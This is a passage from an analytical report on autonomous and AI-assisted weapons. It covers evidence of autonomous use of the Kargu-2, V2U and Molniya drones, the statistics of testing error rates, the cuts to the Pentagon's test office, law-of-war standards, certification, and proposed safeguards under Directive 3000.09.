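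The denials come from people with an interest in selling the drone, and STM's marketing has not always matched them. In 2025 STM called a Kargu with a new radio-emission seeker "fully autonomous", even though its product page describes an operator steering that version to the target by camera. None of this settles what happened in 2020. Kallenborn thinks the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use, but he also explains that the question may stay open because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in either mode.

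If soldiers did use the Kargu-2 autonomously, it was far riskier than the Harpy. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu describes it as a weapon designed for use against people. He thinks commanders could almost entirely avoid confusing fighters with civilians by using it only where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to keep them away. It could still attack retreating soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A camera might recognise a man throwing away his rifle, but probably not one who is unconscious, bleeding internally or unable to get the rifle off his shoulder.

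Nobody has published how many autonomous attacks the Kargu-2 made in Libya, if any, or whom it hit, so its error rate there is unknown.

### The V2U and a later Russian drone

The evidence of autonomous use is better for the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the drone's main feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). Russian forces were then using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. It carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia processor. Because it has only one satellite-navigation module, the agency presumed that it navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

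CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the V2U drone is "likely" the first fully autonomous system Russia has fielded in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted drones found none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control them. The drones kept flying through jamming, chose targets independently and seemed to coordinate as a group using visual markings on one another.

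Reports differ somewhat on the V2U drone's radio equipment. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and Calibre Defence mentions a radio relay. The equipment may vary between drones, or the modem may be for something other than control, such as sending back data. But a mobile connection could in principle also carry orders, which is a reason to say only that the drone likely chooses targets without supervision.

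CSIS writes that Russia has continued to use and modify the V2U despite civilian casualties, but gives no casualty figure. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) mentions attacks on groups of people, including at markets, but software wrote this summary from news coverage, so it is weak evidence for any particular incident.

Even a well-documented attack on a market would be hard to classify without the target profile. The software might have mistaken a stall for a military vehicle, or it might have been programmed to attack groups of people and correctly recognised one. Better recognition would prevent the first kind of attack but make the second more efficient. No one has published the V2U's target profile, the number of its engagements or the share that were wrong.

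Investigators learned more from a different Russian drone, a Molniya, which killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing aircraft of foam and plywood that Russian volunteers first built in garages, and most versions need a pilot. This one carried an Nvidia module with unencrypted object-recognition software that Ukrainian investigators could still read, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Investigators rarely have readable software to show them which objects a weapon was programmed to recognize, and they can't tell from the outside of a Kargu-2.

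*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, says that operators had first directed the drone towards a particular place. Investigators who compared its wreckage with that from several other attacks believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026).

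But the deaths may not have come from a recognition error. The drone was apparently heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall. Fragments from the explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). By this report's definitions, that makes the strike an inaccurate shot, and also a wrong engagement if the petrol station was not a lawful target. The case is good evidence that Russia is testing autonomous target selection in a city, but it can't show how often the software selects the wrong target.

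### Recognising objects and judging people

A radar is a military object wherever it stands, but a person with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or a prisoner. Many specialists therefore accept unsupervised attacks on some objects but oppose, or at least question, such attacks on people.

Michael Horowitz's office in the Pentagon rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he finds it easier to imagine an army proving in tests that software can target enemy ships or planes very accurately than proving that it can attack individual people. It would be harder still to prove that software can judge, without human intervention, whether a person is a combatant. As a rule of thumb, he says, the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how such weapons could work. He can imagine an air-to-air missile that looks for its own target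 and that nobody can overrule after launch, or a pilotless aircraft sent to hunt enemy bombers. An autonomous tank would need much more human oversight, because it could meet so many different situations and targets.

This claim is about relative difficulty, and identifying ships and aircraft can still be difficult. Patriot's software misclassified a Tornado as a missile, and Shaya's radar network misidentified most vehicles once the scenery changed. A warship may also share a strait with merchant and allied ships. But these errors concern physical facts, so a better sensor or more training data can reduce them.

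A person's status isn't always a physical fact that a sensor could measure. Suppose software recognises people carrying rifles without error. It finds 100 of them, of whom 80 are active fighters, 12 are farmers guarding their land and 8 are fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. If it attacks them all, 20 per cent of the attacks are wrong, although every label was correct. The philosopher Leonard Kahn, whom Deveraux cites, goes further and says there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, adds that even a weapon that could tell combatants from civilians might be unable to identify which combatants it may lawfully attack, because that depends on context, which is often political.

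The ICRC gives similar reasons for proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It finds it hard to envisage a realistic combat situation without a significant risk that such a weapon would unlawfully attack civilians, or combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering. An army that uses a weapon unable to spare these combatants may in effect be refusing to take prisoners, which the law forbids.

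The ICRC would also restrict which objects these weapons may attack. Tanks, missiles, warships and military radars are military "by nature", whereas a bus becomes a military objective only while it carries soldiers. If the soldiers get off between the launch and the strike, the bus is civilian again and looks just the same. A tank can't change back in this way, so a long search carries less risk of hitting something that has become protected. (Its crew might surrender, but Sparrow concedes that in several kinds of warfare a robot could plausibly recognise surrender with high accuracy, and that in some roles the question seldom arises.)

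Deveraux is more optimistic that machines could identify human targets. He sees no technological reason why a machine couldn't recognise the typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and a position in enemy-held territory, and he expects progress on recognising surrender too. Those signs would work better against a uniformed army than against an armed group in civilian clothes. They also show only that somebody was probably a fighter, which is not enough to justify attacking him if he is now lying wounded, still in uniform.

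The best argument for these weapons is that they could hold fire when a frightened soldier might not. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made it in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to save his own life. A robot has no life to lose, so it could move closer and fire only if fired upon. In Heyns's words, it "can shoot second". He thought a weapon limited to returning fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal standard, but one that had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

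Fear and haste did contribute to several of the wrong engagements described earlier, so the comparison is fair. But a machine has this advantage only if someone has programmed it to wait and it can survive being shot at. The Harpy, the Kargu-2 and the V2U attack by diving at the target and exploding, so shooting second is hardly an option for them. No one has published a comparison of wrong engagements by unsupervised weapons and by soldiers in similar combat. Nasu suggests comparing autonomous weapons with long-range artillery that hits everyone in an area. An autonomous weapon that picked out fighters with moderate accuracy could do less harm than a barrage but more than a careful sniper, so whether it reduces harm depends on which of them it replaces.

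### Missions for unsupervised weapons

Deveraux proposes three kinds of mission for such weapons and assumes the first ones will operate far from civilians and friendly forces. His monograph is one author's argument for a change in policy, and he says his scenarios depend on significant advances in targeting.

The most straightforward mission is hunting critical targets, above all air-defence radars, which are hard to find, may be anywhere in a large area deep in enemy territory, and have distinctive signals. Deveraux would also have the weapons hunt rocket launchers, which they could recognise by their rocket pods, and command posts, which would appear as tents with heavy radio emissions. He grants that these targets have less distinct signatures. A field hospital or an aid agency's camp might also have tents and radios, so the profile for a command post would probably need more criteria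 for ruling sites out than for identifying them.

The second mission is protection. Deveraux imagines a swarm of small drones that surrounds a unit and rams enemy drones. Most mistakes would damage only equipment. An operator could supervise the swarm on a tablet but let it work alone if the unit was about to be overrun, when Deveraux thinks less certainty about targets is acceptable. He warns that the swarm might have trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, so planners would have to keep it out of airspace that friendly crews use.

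The third is denying ground to an enemy with an "aerial minefield" of loitering munitions. These would improve on buried mines, which explode under anyone, because they could attack only tracked or armoured vehicles, and a commander with a working link could switch them off to let civilians through. Another version has a much looser target profile. The munitions watch a supply route and attack any group of three or more vehicles, or any bulk fuel carrier. The World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, which had three vehicles, would fit this profile, as would a tanker supplying a town's petrol stations. Choosing a route that the enemy must use, and limiting attacks to the hours of an offensive, would raise the share of military traffic but would not rule out civilian vehicles that fit the profile.

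Deveraux acknowledges that many of these strikes would go unobserved, and that an aerial minefield might attack without anyone knowing. He suggests sending reconnaissance afterwards to confirm what the weapons hit. But armies most want unsupervised weapons where jamming and air defences keep their own people and aircraft away, which is also where a reconnaissance flight is least likely to get through.

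## Testing an error rate and judging whether it is low enough

If nobody can observe what an unsupervised weapon hits, its users need to know its error rate before they launch it. They can only learn the rate by testing, and proving that it is low takes a great many trials.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a weapon has a probability *p* of making an error in each trial, and no trial affects another, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually take the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent as the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. When *n* is large, the bound is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. 300 trials without an error are therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Each error increases the number of trials needed to support the same bound.

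| Errors in the test | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Testers who keep going until the result looks good need even more trials. A good weapon can also fail the test. One that errs on average once in 3,000 trials has a third of the error rate that a 0.1 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error.

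The meaning of the result depends on what the testers showed the weapon. If it ignored 300 buses, its false alarm rate is probably below 1 per cent, but the share of engagements that would be wrong can be much higher. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them targets, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent gives about 10 wrong labels alongside 19 right ones. Without a human check, a third of the engagements would be wrong. To get that share below 10 per cent, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.2 per cent, and showing that takes about 1,400 trials on vehicles that are not targets, without a false alarm.

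### Why 3,000 trials may count as 30

Weapon trials are seldom independent. Suppose testers fly a drone over 30 sites 100 times each, and the software always gives the same answer at a given site. The 3,000 trials then provide only 30 independent results, so the upper bound on the error rate is 10 per cent instead of 0.1. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that repeating tests under the same conditions does not show how a system performs in others. Weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces can combine in "billions to trillions" of ways. Ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion combinations.

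Testers don't have to try every condition. If they draw conditions at random, in proportion to how often the weapon will meet them, the 3/*n* rule holds for the average error rate. But they don't know those proportions before a war, and the enemy has good reason to change them. An average can also hide a high error rate in a rare condition. If 1 per cent of the trials take place in snow, 3,000 trials without an error include only 30 in snow, and the error rate there could still be 10 per cent.

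Test ranges leave out much of what happens in combat. The US office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, reviews the adequacy of testing every year. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. In some cases the services had fielded a system before any operational test, or had tested a version that differed from the fielded one. In others, safety rules or range limits made the conditions unrealistic.

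### Updates and new missions

A test result applies to the version of the software tested. Teaching a neural network to recognise one more vehicle changes many of the numbers inside it, so it may start to label other vehicles differently. Engineers can test the new version on stored images with little effort, which catches some of these changes, but only in conditions they have already recorded. An army that updated its software every month and wanted 3,000 new trials each time would have to run 100 a day. Refusing updates is no safer, because updates also correct known faults and adapt the software to new decoys.

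Software that keeps learning in the field is even harder to test, and any test result is only a "snapshot", as the Department of Defense puts it. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle that got stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and testers would have to find out what it now does on other brown ground. Such software can also lose the ability to handle rare situations because it seldom meets them.

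Militaries sometimes use an existing weapon for a new mission. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for buildings and other fixed targets, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. A crew can notice when a new use stops working, but an unsupervised weapon needs new tests because its old ones may not have included anything like the new mission.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run a million engagements overnight, including ones too dangerous or expensive to stage. It is very good at finding failures, because engineers can vary the light, the angle and the clutter until the targeting software makes a mistake. They can then set up the same situation on a range to see whether the mistake also happens there.

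Simulation is much weaker as proof that failures are rare. A million clean runs put the error rate in the simulator below 0.0003 per cent. If one real encounter in 100 involves something that nobody modelled, such as the interference that gave a Patriot battery a false missile track, the real error rate could still be close to 1 per cent, and another million runs would not reduce that uncertainty. Live trials therefore have to check the simulator's predictions. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to do this. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre worked, recommends that the Pentagon supply shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. It also warns that good technical scores may not mean good performance in operations.

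### Testing the person along with the machine

In three of the four arrangements, the error rate depends on both a person and the machine. Trials have to test the two together, because an operator's score on random pictures poorly predicts how many of the software's actual mistakes the operator will catch.

The 3/*n* rule also applies to people. To show that a crew misses fewer than 10 per cent of the software's errors, the crew must catch about 30 in a row. Testers can present 30 false tracks in an afternoon, but the crew will then be expecting them. If a false track appears only once in 100 shifts in real service, a realistic test would take 3,000 shifts. Testers can compromise by inserting occasional false tracks during ordinary duty, provided that nobody can fire on them.

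DOT&E wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. Surveys can show that a crew feels overloaded, but a crew that trusts its software too much may report feeling fine. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet mature. Its guidebook also excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", which seems to leave out software that only nominates targets, even though a strike may depend on its recommendations.

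### Published results and the shrinking test office

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E had enough data to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them effective, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. The drop may be chance, because four or fewer of 11 systems would be found effective about one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed. These figures don't measure targeting errors, since the office also oversees tests of trucks and health-record software, and a weapon can be ineffective without ever hitting the wrong target. The summary of the office's report gives no rate of wrong engagements for any weapon.

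There are often too few results for a single type of weapon to estimate a rate reliably. According to FlightGlobal, the AARGM-ER, a US Navy missile that homes in on radars like the HARM, succeeded in one of three tests in fiscal 2025. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. It also doesn't show that the missile chose a wrong target in the other two tests.

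Tests from fiscal 2026 would normally appear in the next annual report, but the public may not be able to see it. By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from Sen. Warren's office (2026). The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. In mid-August, POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still online and only the links to them had been removed. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft defence bill of 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the availability of the reports.

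The office itself is shrinking. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts, arguing that it performed "redundant, nonessential" functions and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, traces the effect:

| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
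|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

(Sen. Warren's letter, which also cites the audit, gives 126 posts before the cuts.) The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. With 30 posts, that was almost six programmes per post instead of three.

The Pentagon's budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) proposes a further cut in funding for operational test and evaluation, from $336.1 million in fiscal 2026 to $112.4 million in fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee wants to give the test and evaluation office new duties for testing autonomous weapons.

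Hegseth has a point that testing takes time. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. The armed services will still test their own weapons, but the cuts weaken the independent check on whether those tests were realistic. Judging by the office's own figures, that check seems worth having.

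### What the law requires

Testing can measure a weapon's error rate, but people must still decide whether that rate is low enough. The law of war imposes three duties that affect this decision. Most states have accepted them in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and most of the treaty's rules on attacks also bind states that are not parties to it, such as the United States.

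*Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected.

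None of these duties sets a numerical error rate. They apply to each attack separately and depend on what the attacker could reasonably know. In an example from *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the strike unforeseeably kills 15. The attack was proportionate as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. The paper adds that the law has no accepted definition of "excessive". An attack on the wrong target can be lawful if the attackers checked properly, and attackers who checked nothing can break the law even if they happen to hit a real target.

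A 2012 Human Rights Watch report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In response, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could direct it at a military target in any of the circumstances it is meant for. Iraq's Scud missiles were not unlawful in themselves in 1991, because they could hit troops in open desert, but firing them at cities was unlawful. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert if its users can keep it there. A weapon built for use against people in towns would have to be able to tell soldiers from civilians.

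Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that the law may not set a stricter standard for autonomous weapons than for weapons that people operate. Enemies can fool a machine by posing as civilians, just as they have fooled soldiers for centuries. Proportionality is harder for a machine to judge. Software could estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but the value of destroying a command post depends on the state of the war, and falls once the enemy's forces are in disarray.

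Human Rights Watch had argued that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians, read people's intentions or feel compassion. Sharkey wrote in 2011 that sensors could "just about tell us that something resembles a human, but little else". Software has improved since, so the part of this criticism about recognition has aged, but reading intentions remains difficult. (So has part of the reply. Schmitt and Thurnher thought a ban premature because no such weapon had left the drawing board, which is no longer true if the V2U works as Ukrainian specialists describe.)

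Their legal distinction seems sound, but it settles less than it appears to. Almost any weapon is lawful somewhere, so whether using it is lawful depends almost entirely on a commander's forecast that no civilians will be in the area, and in Kabul such a forecast was wrong within minutes. Their rule against asking more of machines describes the law as they read it, but states can still agree on something stricter, as many did when they banned anti-personnel mines.

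### Three possible standards

A state could define "low enough" as an error rate no higher than a reasonable human's, no higher than that of the best means available, or below a fixed ceiling. The same weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose an autonomous weapon is wrong in 2 per cent of its engagements, competent soldiers doing the same job are wrong in 3 per cent, and the ceiling is 1 per cent. The force also has a drone whose operator approves each target, which is wrong in only 0.5 per cent but needs a radio link. The autonomous weapon meets the human standard but exceeds the ceiling, and it fails the best-means standard whenever the drone has a working link.

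| Standard | If the drone's link works | If the enemy jams it |
|---|---|---|
| As good as a reasonable human | Autonomous weapon allowed | Allowed |
| As good as the best available means | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Below a fixed ceiling of 1% | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The human standard fits Schmitt and Thurnher's view of the law and is easy to explain. It is hard to apply, because nobody has published a reliable rate of wrong engagements for soldiers. Testers would need about 2,300 trials each for the machine and for people to have a four in five chance of confirming that a machine with a 1 per cent error rate beats people with a 2 per cent rate. The result also depends on which people they test, since a rested crew with a good view will do better than a frightened one at night. A machine that matches human accuracy but makes ten times as many engagements will hit ten times as many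 wrong targets.

The duty of precaution leads most naturally to a standard that requires the best available means. This standard can count in favour of autonomy as well as against it, because commanders might have to use an autonomous weapon if it were the most accurate option. The standard also rises as technology improves. Schmitt and Thurnher note that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today. The word "available" weakens the standard, because an army that never buys the better weapon can say it had no alternative.

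A fixed ceiling is the simplest to test, since 300 trials without an error are enough for a ceiling of 1 per cent if the trials are realistic and independent. But a ceiling on the share of wrong engagements depends on the base rate, so the same weapon may pass in a desert and fail in a town. In the jammed case above, the ceiling rules out the autonomous weapon and leaves the attack to soldiers who are wrong more often. Applying the ceiling to the soldiers as well would rule out any attack.

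The best-means standard is probably the most sensible, because it compares real choices in the place where the attack will happen. A ceiling on the error rate would still be useful, to stop an army from using a very bad weapon just because its other weapons are worse.

### Certifying the weapon instead of checking at the last moment

Sharkey cites Missy Cummings's Tomahawk experiment against human approval, but Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws a different conclusion from such evidence. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that states should require "meaningful human certification" instead of asking for "meaningful human control".

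She first notes that "control" is vague. It might mean that somebody launches the weapon from thousands of miles away, or that somebody watches until impact and can abort. In the second case, the person deciding whether to abort is short of time, under stress and prone to ignore evidence. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the pilots had first flown close past the helicopters to look at them. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

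Cummings therefore wants people to exercise control earlier, in two layers. A senior decision maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The makers and the military would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies such targets and responds to changes significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. She would hold both to international standards and end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. In her view, Tomahawk missiles already meet the standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought that software using machine learning to find moving targets fell far short of it, but that armies would be obliged to use such software if it ever proved better than people.

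The main objection is that nobody can certify a weapon for unforeseen conditions. Cummings largely concedes this, writing that engineers can't predict with much assurance how such software will behave in those conditions and don't know how to test it for possible errors. Her first layer can fail too. In Belgrade, senior officials had approved the target, and a perfectly certified weapon would still have hit the Chinese embassy.

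Part of the answer is to certify systems for a narrower range of uses. The Department of Defense describes certifying a system task by task, much as an army qualifies a human operator, and withholding certification for tasks at which the system has not proved trustworthy. A certificate might cover only tracked vehicles in open desert, seen from above, with one version of the software. It would lapse with the next major update, and a commander would have to confirm before launch that the conditions still held. The commander would still have to make a judgment, but with more time than an operator has in the last seconds before a strike.

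An army can also combine certification with a last-moment check by an operator. If a weapon's certified error rate is 1 per cent and the operator stops half of its errors, the combined rate is 0.5 per cent. Proving that rate for the machine alone would take about 600 trials without an error, instead of the 300 needed for 1 per cent. The operator may also notice something the certification did not cover, such as refugees riding on a captured tank. But the army can count on that improvement only if it has tested the operator as well.

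## Rules and safeguards proposed for each arrangement

An army that finds too many errors in a test can improve the weapon, use it for fewer tasks or add a check. Governments, lawmakers and campaigners have proposed rules of all three kinds, but a safeguard that works in one arrangement may do nothing in another. For example, more time would have helped the people who reviewed the school at Minab, but it would not help with a Harpy, which has no reviewer, and a ship's crew facing a fast missile cannot take longer to decide.

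| Arrangement | Safeguards | Errors they should prevent | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person picks the target | Somebody outside the team argues against the target; a last look at who is nearby; an abort command | Misread video, and bystanders whom the crew overlooked | Mistakes that anyone with the same evidence would make |
| A person approves a nomination | Evidence that the software did not use; enough time for review | Wrong nominations approved out of habit or haste | False records that no other source contradicts |
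| A person can stop the weapon | Training, manual modes, a clear display of the current mode, a quick shutdown | False tracks, misunderstood settings, repeated wrong engagements | A wrong engagement that is over before anyone notices |
| A person only sets limits beforehand | Limits on target type, area, duration and number of engagements | Attacks on lookalikes or late arrivals, and many attacks from one fault | Mistakes inside the limits |

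When a person picks the target, the remedies are mostly procedural, such as the red team that the Air Force's inspector general recommended after the Kabul strike. Checking again who is nearby each time the target moves somewhere new would address the error in Kabul better than following the car for another hour.

### Evidence and review time for approvals

An officer who approves nominations needs evidence that the software did not use, and time to examine it. Commanders can easily underestimate that time. Suppose a careful review takes 15 minutes, one officer works an eight-hour shift, and unreviewed nominations lapse. The officer can then review 32 nominations. The next table applies this limit to the three threshold settings from the earlier example, with 20 real targets among 1,000 vehicles. It assumes the officer rejects 90 per cent of the wrong labels and 5 per cent of the right ones.

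| Threshold | Nominations | Hours to review them all | Right engagements from one shift | Wrong engagements from one shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 216 | 54 | 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 68 | 17 | 8 or 9 | 2 |
| High | 19 | 5 | 13 | 0 or 1 |

At the high threshold, the software misses six of the 20 targets, so the officer never sees them. This setting still leads to the most correct engagements, because the officer doesn't spend the shift on false nominations. The comparison slightly overstates the high threshold's advantage, since the five wrong labels that pass it are the ones that look most like targets. If the officer caught only half of those, there would be two or three wrong engagements, about as many as at the other settings, but still more correct ones. A commander who is short of reviewers should probably raise the threshold before asking anyone to work faster.

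Official rules contain little about a minimum review time or a second source. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires neither, though it does require technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

In the UN negotiations in Geneva, the closest thing to a safeguard for programs that nominate targets for human approval is a line in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) that says states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The text is a December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and governments changed it heavily before adopting a final version. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it leaves out programs whose nominations always need approval, even if the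 approval takes 20 seconds.

The law of war still applies to such approvals, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The arrangement behind Lavender's list seems to have the fewest rules of its own beyond that law.

### Training, manual modes and shutdown for supervised defences

The American directive requires a weapon's controls to be easy for a trained operator to understand, to give clear feedback on the system's status and to come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are relevant to the death of the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, which followed a misunderstood order. A display that showed "free to fire" instead of "ready" might have prevented the launch.

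The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained, and review the training periodically so that crews understand a system's limits under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. Such training addresses misplaced trust, which contributed to the loss of the Tornado. But a crew that has completed the course may still fail to question a false track after hundreds of shifts.

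The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, as the Arms Control Association describes it, would require fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. Manual control protects against software that selects the wrong target. That clearly happened in only one of the six shootdowns compared earlier, and people selected or approved most of the other targets. Manual control can also make things worse if the crew has not practised it, or if the threat is a ballistic missile that nobody can engage by hand in time. In most of the six shootdowns, a working IFF system and a better-informed crew would have helped more.

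Shutdown limits how often an error repeats. In the earlier example, a faulty weapon that fired every 10 seconds made six wrong engagements in the 60 seconds its crew needed to halt it. If a clearer display cut that time to 30 seconds, the weapon would make three. Shutdown can prevent all of them only if the crew notices the fault before the first shot.

The committee's draft would also create a repository of incidents covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most valuable part, because few become public now. Suppose the repository listed 40 wrong engagements that crews had stopped in time and 10 that they hadn't. The crews would then have stopped 80 per cent of the software's errors, which nobody could calculate from the 10 failures alone. The estimate would be too low if crews failed to report their successes, and too high if they covered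 up their mistakes.

### Limits for unsupervised weapons

Under the December 2025 draft, if a weapon chooses its own targets, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.

To keep these limits in force, states should also make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or neutralises itself. Otherwise a drone that lands unexploded could still attack someone the next day. The weapon also should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, for example by learning during the mission, without human intervention.

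A time limit can reduce the number of wrong attacks without increasing the share of attacks that are right. Suppose a weapon attacks the first match that appears in its area, and real targets and lookalikes each turn up at random, on average once every two hours. The weapon has a 15 per cent chance of attacking something in ten minutes and is almost certain to attack in nine hours, but half of its attacks will be wrong in either case. A time limit does increase the share of right attacks if the target is already there at launch, or if the commander knows when it will appear.

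An area limit can fail if the weapon miscalculates its position. A drone that loses satellite navigation and misidentifies the terrain may search the wrong valley without its software detecting that it has left the permitted area.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", doesn't require a person to select or approve each target. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague. Vague wording is sensible for a standard that has to cover both a ship's gun and a drone over a town, but it makes it hard to tell when an army has broken the standard. For example, inspectors could disagree about whether 20 seconds per name is "appropriate".

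The directive's strictest procedure applies to autonomous weapons, with exemptions for a few uses. Senior officials must approve a non-exempt weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

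| Weapon and intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended for autonomous use | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised; defends bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against urgent or massed attacks by engaging objects | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised; defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by engaging objects | Exempt |
| Autonomous; uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming | Exempt |
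| Any other autonomous weapon, including a supervised one that selects people as targets | Required |

Exempt weapons still need testing, training and a legal review. Defensive systems seem to be exempt because they shoot at missiles and drones under human supervision. But crewed aircraft are also objects, so a Patriot battery guarding an air base would apparently qualify for the exemption, even though Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

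The procedure also deals with two weaknesses of testing. If a modified weapon differs substantially from the approved version in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, it may need a new review. And a commander may not use an exempt weapon outside the exempt purposes without approval. A commander could still order a drone like the Altius into autonomous use within minutes, but doing so without approval would break policy.

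The directive doesn't ban unsupervised weapons or weapons that select people as targets. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no official statement ruling it out. Projects such as Whiplash, which is developing armed jet skis, could eventually produce one.

### The ordered revision and the dispute with Anthropic

The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to review and update the directive. The memorandum also told agencies to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and war. The requirements above date from 2023, and a revision could change any of them.

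Just Security said the update should settle two questions of definition. The first is how closely grouped targets must be to count as a "specific target group", as in the earlier example of the scattered tanks. The second concerns what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems work as teammates of human officers, planning and carrying out several steps of an operation. The directive's categories describe weapons, and it is unclear which of them would apply to software that plans an operation and passes the plan to ordinary missiles.

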